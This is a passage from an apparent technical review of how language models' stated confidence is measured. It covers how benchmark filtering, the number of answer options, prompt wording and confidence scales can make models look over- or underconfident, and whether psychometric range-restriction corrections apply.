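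Something like this happened to Humanity's Last Exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Across eight models, accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. If confidence stayed the same, overconfidence would fall by the same amount. The checkers used models' answers to help flag suspicious items, which may have tilted some repairs towards those answers. Even the full 10 points would explain only a small part of a calibration error above 70%.

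SimpleQA has fewer faults. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of its questions were flawed. But Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels, duplicates and an uneven mix of topics, and cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*.

In one case, the filter directly favored questions that made a model overconfident. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) had expert writers compose quiz questions as a series of clues, from hard to easy, while watching what GPT-3.5 guessed after each sentence. The guess had to stay wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and the instructions encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. In live matches against 17 human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than people did, and Sung and colleagues concluded that people were better calibrated though less accurate. But the writers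 had tuned the clues to mislead a model and stay clear for humans. If they had tuned the clues to mislead people instead, the same teams might well have looked worse calibrated than the models.

### How long a filter lasts

Filtering questions with older models might not affect the results for newer ones. Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions in May and June 2026, using models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By November, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try.

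Questions filtered to be hard for some models are also somewhat harder for others, because models tend to fail the same questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four closely related versions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models they tested failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong or missing answers. Wei and colleagues had checked whether SimpleQA was also hard for Anthropic's Claude models, which were not used to filter its questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, partly because it declined to answer 35% of them.

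Progress on the other two benchmarks has been slower. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported that the best model on their cleaned version of SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6, compared with a best score of 44.8 on the original set a year earlier. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. On Humanity's Last Exam, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reported that most models still had a calibration error above 70%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found in 2026 that all twelve models they compared were overconfident on a hard subset that included questions from this exam.

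### Solved benchmarks and fixed shares

As models improve, a benchmark that could show only overconfidence becomes one that can show little except underconfidence. A model that gets 97.8% right can be overconfident by at most 2.2 points. If each of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested had stated 90% confidence on every question, the best would have been underconfident by 8 points and the weakest overconfident by 21. When researchers find underconfidence on an old benchmark and overconfidence on a new one, the difference may therefore come from the benchmarks' ages.

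Wrong answer keys matter again near the top of the scale. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly with 100% confidence scores 97% and looks 3 points overconfident.

The designers of some tests choose what share of the answers is correct. In HaluEval, 52% of the ready-made answers are correct, and Michael and colleagues found an average rating of 69%. Suppose that average came from a model that rates correct answers at 80% and false ones at 57%. With those same ratings, its bias score could be positive or negative, depending on the mix of correct and false answers.

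| Share of supplied answers that are correct | Mean rating | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | +0.49 |
| 52% | 69% | +0.17 |
| 74% | 74% | 0 |
| 90% | 78% | −0.12 |

This model doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones very well, which is a weakness whatever the proportion of each. Whether it rates answers too high or too low on average depends on how many false ones the benchmark's designers included. A model that rates most answers as likely to be correct will do badly on HaluEval but might do fine on other benchmarks.

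### People ask hard questions too

Filtering the questions doesn't make the results on these benchmarks wrong. It explains why accuracy is low, but a model can still lower its confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence each time. Phan and colleagues likewise argue that models scoring this low should recognise their uncertainty.

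The argument is strongest for questions that are visibly hard. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many pairs of tendons attach to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. A model doesn't need to know that the questions were filtered to suspect that its answer might be wrong. Trick questions look like ordinary ones, so the filter is a better excuse for overconfidence on them. Low accuracy alone can't explain why calibration error differs between models on the same questions. On the text-only part of the exam, DeepSeek-R1 was right less often than o3-mini (8.5% against 13.4%) but had a lower calibration error (73% against 80%).

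Some hard questions are ones people want answered. Khaitan and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures, without selecting for ones the model had failed. Its confidence was between 50 and 59% on 42 of the 87 problems, and it solved two of those. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Answering 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. These estimates would badly mislead a mathematician deciding how much computing time to spend on a problem, even though the model is better calibrated on school science.

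Generalising is difficult. Gigerenzer and colleagues could list every large city in West Germany and draw from the list, but no such list exists for the questions people ask chatbots. A pupil checking homework asks very different questions from an engineer with a bug that two colleagues have failed to fix. Some users also filter questions as a benchmark builder does, by turning to a second model only when the first has failed. If the same questions are hard for both models, these users get the same result as in the example with 300 failed questions, where the second model's confidence is 70% but its accuracy is 57%.

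## Do binary and multi-option questions give different answers?

The number of answer options changes how often a guess succeeds, so it can change a model's bias score even if the questions test the same knowledge. A random guess has a 50% chance of being right on a true-or-false question and a 10% chance on a question with ten options. When researchers have changed the format and asked models to state their confidence, accuracy has usually changed much more than confidence.

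### Chance floors

With K equally likely options, blind guessing is right 1/K of the time, which is 1/2 for two options, 1/4 for four and 1/10 for ten. A judge who knows nothing should score near 1/K, though bad luck or misleading questions can lead any judge to score lower.

The floor also limits which levels of confidence make sense. If a judge's probabilities for K options add up to 100%, the option it rates most likely must get at least 1/K. On a true-or-false question, a judge that gives its own answer 40% is giving the other answer 60%, so it should switch. On a question with ten options, 40% can be a sensible level of confidence in the top answer.

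If a judge uses every confidence level from the floor to 100% equally often, its mean confidence is halfway between the two. Whether it looks overconfident depends on the number of options.

| Options | Chance floor | Mean confidence | Bias score at 70% correct | Lowest possible bias score at 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | −0.075 | −0.45 |
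| 10 | 10% | 55% | −0.15 | −0.60 |

At 70% accuracy, this judge looks 5 points overconfident with two options and 7.5 points underconfident with four. The highest possible bias score is +0.30 in every row, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Extra options therefore leave more room for underconfidence but not for overconfidence.

In some benchmarks, the chance of guessing correctly varies from question to question. Questions in MMLU-Pro, which *I-CALM* (2026) used to test GPT-4o mini, have between four and ten options, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right on some questions and a 10% chance on others.

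### Equal accuracy is not equal knowledge

The table compares tests on which the judge is equally accurate, but 70% correct takes more knowledge when there are more options. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/K.

To get 70% of the questions right, the judge must know 40% of the answers with two options, 60% with four and 67% with ten. If it instead knows 40% of the answers regardless of the number of options, its accuracy falls as options are added, and the results are quite different.

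| Options | Share correct | Bias score if confidence is spread evenly above the floor | Bias score if confidence is always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 55% | +0.075 | +0.05 |
| 10 | 46% | +0.09 | +0.14 |

The judge that spreads its confidence evenly is now overconfident in every format, while the one that always reports 60% confidence goes from underconfident to overconfident as the number of options grows.

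A formula explains the difference. Let t be the position of mean confidence between the floor (t = 0) and certainty (t = 1). Then

bias = (1 − 1/K)(t − k).

If t and k stay the same, adding options makes the bias larger but never reverses it. The bias can change direction only if the judge doesn't adjust its confidence when the floor changes, like the judge that always says 60%. People in Grieco and Hogarth's quizzes showed the same pattern, underestimating their scores with two options and overestimating them with five.

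Real questions don't follow the formula exactly, because wrong options can be tempting or easy to rule out. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models averaged about 94% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer and did worse on true-or-false questions, even though a random guess is more likely to be right on those. A single restrictive word can reverse the answer to a true-or-false question. However, the study used different questions for each format, and only 32 of each. Comparing benchmarks has the same weakness. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on five-option LSAT-AR and underconfident on four-option SciQ, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

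### Adding options to the same questions

Chhikara had six models, including GPT-4o, answer the same SimpleQA questions both in their own words and by choosing from four options. GPT-4o-mini wrote the three distractors, or plausible wrong answers, for each question. All six models were far more accurate with options.

| Model | Correct, own words | Correct, four options | Highest possible mean confidence, own words | Highest possible mean confidence, four options |
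|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 47% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 46% | 85% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 45% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 44% | 86% | 80% |

Chhikara reports accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. The last two columns show accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest possible mean confidence given those results. A model's true mean confidence equals this figure if the model was overconfident at every confidence level, and most of the miscalibration was overconfidence.

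Accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, while the highest possible mean confidence changed by less than 6 points. The large improvement in calibration therefore seems to have come almost entirely from higher accuracy. However, the three smallest models declined to answer 19 to 33% of the questions without options and almost none with them, which complicates the comparison.

Guessing accounts for part of the gain in accuracy. If GPT-4o had kept the 35% it got right without options and guessed blindly on the rest, it would have got 51% right. The other 22 points of its gain must come from recognising answers it couldn't produce or ruling out weak distractors. For Llama 3 8B, guessing would account for 24 of the 39 points gained. Adding options turned 1,569 of GPT-4o's wrong answers into right ones, but also turned 137 right answers into wrong ones.

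GPT-4o's good calibration on four-option questions could easily depend on the number of options. By the formula above, getting 73% correct with four options corresponds to knowing about 65% of the answers. If GPT-4o knew the same share of answers in other formats, it would get 82% correct with two options and 68% with ten. If its mean stated confidence were 77% in every format, it would be 5 points underconfident with two options and 9 points overconfident with ten.

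### Changing only the number of options

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) ran the closest test of option count. They used groups of 60 facts in which each answer is right for only one question. Every question therefore had 60 possible answers, from which they drew smaller sets of options. They put each option into a sentence and computed the probability the model gave that sentence. They then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 and used the highest as the model's confidence.

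Accuracy and confidence both fell as options were added, but at different rates. In generative models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster, so the calibration error shrank. In Qwen3.5-4B and the older model BERT, accuracy fell faster at first, so the error grew. Beyond 15 to 20 options, the error levelled off in the larger generative models and in BERT-type models. Most of the models were overconfident by this measure, so the number of options mainly affected the size of the error.

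This result may not carry over to stated confidence. Kissling and colleagues divided a fixed total of 1 among the options, so confidence tends to fall as the number of options grows. A model that writes "90%" doesn't have to divide a total this way. Kissling and colleagues also tested only small and medium-sized models, up to 12 billion parameters.

Adding wrong options in this experiment made the same questions harder, because each extra option is another chance to make a mistake. Chhikara's comparison has the same problem. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) posed each reasoning problem in short-answer, five-option and true-or-false form and compared accuracy, which also depends on format. None of these experiments separates the effect of format from the effect of difficulty.

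Researchers could better isolate the effect of the number of options by adding options so absurd that a model would never pick them. The model's chance of answering correctly would stay the same, so any change in its stated confidence would come from the number alone.

### The same answers in a different prompt

Changing the text before an answer can switch a model between overconfidence and underconfidence, even when difficulty can't have changed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open models on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. They kept each answer and its grade (right or wrong) fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probabilities.

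After the bare question, average token confidence was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability, average token confidence was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. So a researcher could call the same models underconfident or overconfident on the same answers. Most of the change in calibration error came from the instruction in the prompt. A model can reply to a bare question in many ways, such as with a full sentence, which probably lowers the probability of any particular short answer.

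Multiple choice mostly removes this problem, because the answer is a single letter. Changing the text altered the ECE of token confidence by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, compared with 0.287 on average for free-text answers. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other. The comparison is slightly unfair to free text, since even the bare multiple-choice prompt told the model to reply with only a letter. Still, the result is consistent with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which warned that token probabilities were unlikely to be calibrated unless the model could see the options, because the same answer can be phrased in many ways.

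### Options judged one at a time

Researchers can also show a model one option at a time and ask how likely that option is to be correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests six open models this way on MMLU's four-option questions. It measures confidence as a percentage, as a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether the answer is correct.

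Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. It was between 135% and 243% when the prompt presented the options as the user's answers.

Dividing the total by four gives the average confidence in an option, which should be 25%. It was 50 to 79% for answers presented as the model's own and 34 to 61% for answers presented as the user's. These averages show over-prediction, but they don't measure how confident a model would be in the one answer it chose for itself.

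Rescaling these numbers can make a model look underconfident instead of overconfident. Suppose a model gives four options 90%, 60%, 50% and 40% when it judges them separately, and its top-rated option is right 70% of the time on such questions. Its stated confidence in that option is 20 points too high. But the four numbers add up to 240%, and if a researcher rescales them to total 100%, the top-rated option gets 37.5%, which is 32.5 points too low. Michael and colleagues rescaled in this way when the totals weren't 100%, but they asked for all the probabilities in one reply, which makes it easier for a model to keep the total near 100%.

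Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also read the probabilities of the four answer letters directly. Those can't add up to more than 100%, so they can't be too high on average across all the options. The chat versions of the models still had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.42, so their probabilities were wrong in another way, such as being too extreme.

Models were more confident in answers presented as their own, an effect Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. Averaged over the six models, the difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure. On the percentage measure, it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. The bias also appeared on an open-ended version of MMLU, so it doesn't depend on the model seeing a list of options.

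The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones. The models hadn't chosen most of these answers, so the bias can't come from models having picked answers they had good reason to believe. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other.

Kim and Kang found a smaller effect when they supplied wrong answers without saying where they came from. Models were 4.4 points more confident in their own earlier mistakes than in another model's mistakes on the same questions. This could simply be because whatever led a model to a wrong answer also raises its confidence in that answer.

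Judging supplied answers also seems to be hard for these models. In Kim and Kang's tests, the models gave the reference answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer. The wording of a correct answer mattered more. On trivia questions, the models gave the standard form of an answer 11.4 points more confidence than another accepted form. Rephrasing the answers can therefore change the bias score on a benchmark that asks models to rate supplied answers.

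### More than one right answer

A question can also have several correct answers, such as "Name a drug I can take for a headache." In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. They used the same templates throughout and varied details such as the range of years in which a person could have won an award.

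Llama 3.1 70B got 48.0% of questions right when there was one correct answer and 61.7% when there were six. Its confidence fell on almost every measure, but by very different amounts. The table shows the bias in percentage points for three of the study's fifteen measures.

| Correct answers | Share correct | Bias, agreement between repeated answers | Bias, stated confidence | Bias, stated confidence with several candidates |
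|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | +3.3 | +46.8 | +33.9 |
| 2 | 55.4% | −6.5 | +39.3 | +18.5 |
| 4 | 59.9% | −19.7 | +33.2 | +2.2 |
| 6 | 61.7% | −25.8 | +30.6 | −4.8 |

Agreement is the share of repeated replies that give the same answer. Suppose a question has two right answers, ibuprofen and acetaminophen, and a model gives ibuprofen in 12 of 20 replies, acetaminophen in 6 and a wrong answer in 2. The model is right 90% of the time, but an answer of acetaminophen has an agreement of only 30%. When agreement is used to measure confidence, a model that varies between right answers therefore appears less certain than it is.

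Something similar may happen when the prompt asks for several candidate answers with a confidence for each. If the model divides 100% among its candidates as though only one could be right, each gets a smaller share when more of them are correct. The model was overconfident throughout. Its ordinary stated confidence fell only slightly, from 94.8% to 92.3%, so its overconfidence shrank mainly because it got more questions right.

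Confidence went down as the questions got easier, so the fall in agreement isn't ordinary compression. Agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 5.6 points for the smaller 8B version. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the correct answers, so their replies vary more. A researcher who measures confidence by agreement could therefore find a model underconfident because it has learned more correct answers.

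### The confidence scale

Stated confidence changes so little partly because models mostly use a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and it was right on 85% of those questions.

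A model that tends to report the same number whatever the scale can look overconfident or underconfident depending on the ends of the scale. Dai and Wang varied the bottom of the scale and then rescaled the reports to run from 0 to 1. A report of 95 becomes 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 100, but (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 on a scale from 60 to 100. If the model reports 95 on both scales and is right 90% of the time, it is 5 points overconfident on the first and 2.5 points underconfident on the second.

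When the bottom of the scale rose to 60, the models' confidence reports stayed bunched near the top. For Qwen3 30B, the middle 90% of reports covered only 3.1% of the available range. All six models also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the limits.

Dai and Wang found that models' confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Their score measures this separation relative to how well the model does the task, with 1 as the ideal. With the shorter scale, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. This is an improvement in discrimination, so it doesn't show whether the shorter scale makes a model more or less overconfident.

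The labels at the ends of the confidence scale matter too. Dai and Wang told models that the bottom of the scale meant "no confidence", which is ambiguous on a four-option question, where a guess is right 25% of the time. If a model uses 0 for a guess and 100 for certainty, a report of 60 means a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%. A researcher who reads it as 60% underestimates the model's confidence by 10 points. With two options, the error would be 20 points. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided this problem by telling models that 25 meant a random guess.

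### Forecasts with three outcomes

Forecasting questions often ask for a probability from 0 to 100% for every outcome. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. For each match, the models gave the probability of a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes.

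Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias. They averaged the seven models' forecasts and compared them with the results separately for each outcome. The calibration curves broadly followed the diagonal, with deviations in several places. The average forecast probability of a draw was 24.7%, and 27.9% of the matches were draws. The difference of −3.2 points has a 95% interval from −12.5 to +4.9, so 104 matches are too few to rule out a sizeable bias in either direction.

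Part of this result is arithmetic, because the three probabilities add up to 100% and exactly one outcome happens. The average probability and the share of outcomes that happen are therefore both always one third. If the models under-predict draws by 3.2 points, they must over-predict home and away wins by 3.2 points combined. So three-way forecasts can't be too high or too low overall, though they can be too extreme. Averaging several models' forecasts tends to make the probabilities less extreme, which could hide that a single model's forecasts are too extreme, but these models' forecasts were so alike that averaging probably changed little.

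The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast from 0 to 1. The most likely outcome came true in 49.8% of the forecasts with the lowest relative confidence and 73.1% of those with the highest, so the ratings helped distinguish safer forecasts from riskier ones. But Schröder and colleagues did not treat the ratings as probabilities, so the ratings can't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

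The models had more trouble making their probabilities add up when there were many outcomes. None of the 8,736 match forecasts in the main analysis needed rescaling to make the three probabilities total 100%. Before the tournament, the models also gave each of the 48 teams a probability of reaching the semifinals. These should total 400% because four teams get there, but several forecasts did not. Rescaling those forecasts would change every team's probability, and therefore how confident the model appears.

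## Can psychometric corrections for range restriction fix the comparison?

Psychologists who study hiring and admissions often have data on only part of a variable's natural range, and they have formulas to correct for this. The formulas can't determine whether a model is overconfident, because they adjust correlations, while a bias score is a difference between two averages. The reasoning behind the formulas is more useful, since it shows which ways of choosing questions distort a calibration curve.

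### Pilots admitted regardless of their scores

In the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces used aptitude tests to choose trainee pilots and needed to know how well the scores predicted who would finish training. Men with low scores normally never started, so nobody could see how they would have done. To find out, the Army Air Forces admitted one group regardless of their scores. Carretta and Ree (2021) report in *Correction for Range Restriction* that this group had 1,036 men.

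Across the whole group, the combined pilot score correlated 0.64 with graduating. Among the roughly 13% who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, the correlation was only 0.18. For a test of coordination, the correlation dropped from 0.40 to −0.03. Researchers who saw only the qualified men might have scrapped a useful test, because when everyone has a high score, the differences between scores are small and other things mostly decide who graduates.

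The same thing can happen with a language model, where stated confidence corresponds to the test score and a correct answer to graduating. If a model's confidence hardly varies on a benchmark, the correlation between confidence and correctness will be low, even if its confidence is informative across a wider set of questions.

### Thorndike's formula

The usual correction goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903, but most researchers know it as Case 2 of the formulas that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike set out in the 1940s. Let r be the correlation among the selected people, and let U be the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those selected. The estimated correlation among all applicants is

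r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

If r is 0.30 and U is 2, then r_c = 0.60/√1.27 = 0.53.

To see where this comes from, we can measure scores and outcomes in standard deviations among the selected people. The line that predicts outcomes from scores then has a slope of 0.30, and the variance of the outcomes around the line is 1 − 0.30² = 0.91. The formula assumes that this slope and variance are the same for all applicants. The applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 2, so their predicted outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.60 and a variance of 0.36. Adding the variance around the line gives a total variance of 1.27, so the correlation among all applicants is 0.60/√1.27.

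The relationship must therefore be a straight line with equal scatter throughout. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, add that selection must depend on the score alone. Researchers also need to know U, so they must choose a reference population. Carretta and Ree give the example of a law school that wants to know how well an admissions test predicts grades among its own applicants. If the school takes U from national norms, it will probably overcorrect.

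The correction also widens the confidence interval. Carretta and Ree advise applying the formula to both ends of the interval. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.47, which the correction changes to 0.22 to 0.73 when U is 2.

The pilot data give a rough check of the formula. If the pilots' scores followed a normal curve and the standards had kept only the top 13%, U would be about 2.3, and the formula would raise 0.18 to 0.39, still far below 0.64. Chance may explain some of the shortfall, because the qualified group had fewer than 150 men.

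### Direct and indirect selection

Case 2 applies to direct selection, in which an employer or school picks people by the score under study. Le and Schmidt (2006) call it by far the most widely used correction, although direct selection is rare. Selection is usually indirect, based on something else related to the score, such as a total that also includes school grades.

*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admits the top 20% on the sum of a test score and school grades. The two were unrelated among applicants, but their correlation was −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone with a poor test score needed very good grades to get in. The correlation between the test and later success was 0.57 among all applicants and 0.37 among those admitted. Over 1,000 repeats, the formula for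 direct selection gave estimates about 0.10 too low on average.

Thorndike's Case 3 handles this situation. With x for the test, y for the outcome, z for the variable used for selection and U for the ratio of standard deviations of z,

r_c = (r_xy + r_zx r_zy(U² − 1)) / (√(1 + r_zx²(U² − 1)) × √(1 + r_zy²(U² − 1))).

In the simulation, this correction had an average error of 0.01. But it requires the researcher to know what z was and how z relates to both other variables.

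Specialists disagree about how much to correct real data. A well-known 1998 review put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022, Sackett and three co-authors lowered the estimate to 0.31, mainly by removing corrections for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier reviewers took U from studies that tested applicants before hiring and applied it to all studies, although about 80% of the studies had tested current employees. Employers had rarely used the test in question to hire those people, so the range of their scores should have been close to normal. Sackett and colleagues recommend correcting only when there is a sound estimate of U.

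*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies that not correcting amounts to assuming that U is 1. It cites evidence that the standard deviation of ability scores among employees is often only 70-odd percent of that among applicants, which puts U at up to about 1.4. It also points to older reviews in which studies of applicants and of employees found similar correlations. Correcting with a U of 1.4 raises a correlation of 0.25 to 0.34, while a U of 1 leaves it unchanged. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about the value of U, which most of the studies never measured. U is even harder to estimate for language models, because nobody has a list of the questions that people might ask.

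### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Correlations also shrink when researchers measure something inaccurately. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than error. To estimate the correlation between the underlying quantities, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r_t = r / √(R_x R_y).

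Suppose a test correlates 0.24 with supervisors' ratings, which have a reliability of 0.60. Correcting only for errors in the ratings gives a correlation of 0.24/√0.60 = 0.31.

A single answer is a very unreliable measure of a model's success probability. In the earlier example of a judge whose success probability was 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, the variance of the success probabilities was 0.0225. The variance of right-or-wrong answers was 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the reliability of one answer was 0.12. The judge's confidence correlated 0.6 with its success probability but would correlate only 0.6 × √0.12 = 0.21 with whether its answers were right. Dividing 0.21 by √0.12 restores the 0.6. Suvarna and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having agents attempt each task 32 times. If the judge attempted each question 32 times, the reliability would be about 0.81 and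 the observed correlation would be 0.54.

When a study needs to correct for both unreliability and range restriction, the order affects the result, and the advice conflicts. Sackett and colleagues correct for unreliability first if the reliability estimate comes from the selected employees. Carretta and Ree correct for range restriction first if the selection used observed scores.

### Choosing questions by confidence or by difficulty

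Calibration results depend most on whether researchers choose questions by the model's stated confidence or by its chance of success. In the earlier example, the judge's cue identifies easy and hard questions correctly 80% of the time. A calibrated judge reports 0.84 when the cue indicates an easy question and 0.66 when it indicates a hard one. A bolder judge, which treats the cue as always correct, reports 0.90 and 0.60. The table shows what happens when a researcher keeps only some of the 1,000 questions.

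| Questions kept | Share correct, higher report | Share correct, lower report | Bias, calibrated judge | Bias, bolder judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 66% | 0 | 0 |
| Those with the higher report | 84% | – | 0 | +0.06 |
| The hard ones | 60% | 60% | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Those failed on a first try, asked again | 75% | 62% | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Selecting questions by confidence removes part of the calibration curve but leaves the rest unchanged. Selecting questions that are hard or were previously answered wrong lowers the share correct at each level of confidence, so even a calibrated judge looks overconfident.

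A cut on confidence can still change the bias score of a miscalibrated judge. The bolder judge has no bias over all the questions because its errors at the two confidence levels cancel. When only the higher reports are left, it is 6 points overconfident because the cut removed the underconfident answers that had offset its overconfidence.

Oh and colleagues note that direct selection on a predictor distorts its correlation with the outcome but not the regression coefficients. A calibration curve is a regression of correctness on confidence, so it needs no correction after direct selection on confidence. The line behind the hard-easy effect is instead a regression of mean confidence on success probability. Selecting on success probability doesn't change that line, but selecting on confidence can flatten it. If only the answers with a confidence of 0.84 remain, the calibrated judge's mean confidence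 is 0.84 on both easy and hard questions, and the slope falls from 0.36 to zero.

*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) treats range restriction as a missing-data problem. If a university rejects applicants because of a test score, researchers have every applicant's score and lack only the outcomes of those it rejected. They can estimate the missing outcomes from the relationship between scores and outcomes among admitted students. If outcomes are missing because of their own values, that relationship is distorted and can't safely be used to estimate them. A benchmark that keeps only the questions models failed has this problem, because it selects questions by their outcomes.

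### A correlation is not a bias score

Thorndike's formulas and the correction for unreliability can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because they don't include its average confidence or the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a model's confidence has a correlation of 0.30 with correctness, which a researcher corrects to 0.53. If the model added 20 percentage points to every confidence report without going over 100%, both correlations would stay the same, but its bias score would rise by 0.20. At most, the corrections could make comparisons of discrimination across benchmarks fairer.

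Right-or-wrong answers also fit poorly with the assumption of equal scatter. The variance of a single answer with success probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.09 when p is 0.9. The Army Air Forces psychologists had the same problem, because trainees either graduated or did not, and they warned that the formulas were "not strictly applicable" to the kind of correlation they used for such outcomes. In artificial data, Case 2 gave estimates up to 20% too low. In records of about 137,000 trainee pilots in 20 classes, though, correction raised the median correlation from 0.41 to 0.52, close to the 0.50 from a method designed for pass-or-fail outcomes. The assumption can evidently fail without causing a large error.

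Pfaffel and colleagues tested an alternative to Thorndike's correction on simulated applicants. They estimated the probability of success at each score by fitting a curve to the selected applicants, used those probabilities to fill in the missing outcomes at random, and repeated this 20 times. The estimates were generally more accurate than Thorndike's, except when only the top 10% of applicants were selected.

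Their method also estimates the share of all applicants who would have succeeded. The equivalent for a language model is its accuracy on the full pool of questions, which is closer to what a calibration study needs. Subtracting that accuracy from mean confidence over the pool would give a bias score. But researchers would need the model's confidence on every question in the pool, including those they left out, and would have to assume that the pattern above the cut continues below it.

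### The conjecture study

Khaitan and colleagues selected problems by both confidence and difficulty. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, half obscure and half moderately well known. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one within a session or two. Its mean confidence was 61.7%, and it solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after the audit.

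| Stated confidence | Problems | Solutions expected from stated confidence | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22.1 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The model may have been well calibrated, or even underconfident, on the conjectures that the cut at 50% left out. But the cut can't explain the low success rates in the table, because selecting on confidence doesn't change the success rate at the remaining confidence levels. A model calibrated above 50% would have solved about 54 of the problems.

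Underconfidence below the cut could balance the overconfidence above it, as it did for the bolder judge, but only if the model's ratings were too low on a great many problems. Its ratings above the cut implied about 45 more solutions than it found. Offsetting that would take, for example, 450 conjectures below the cut that it rated at 10% and could solve 20% of the time.

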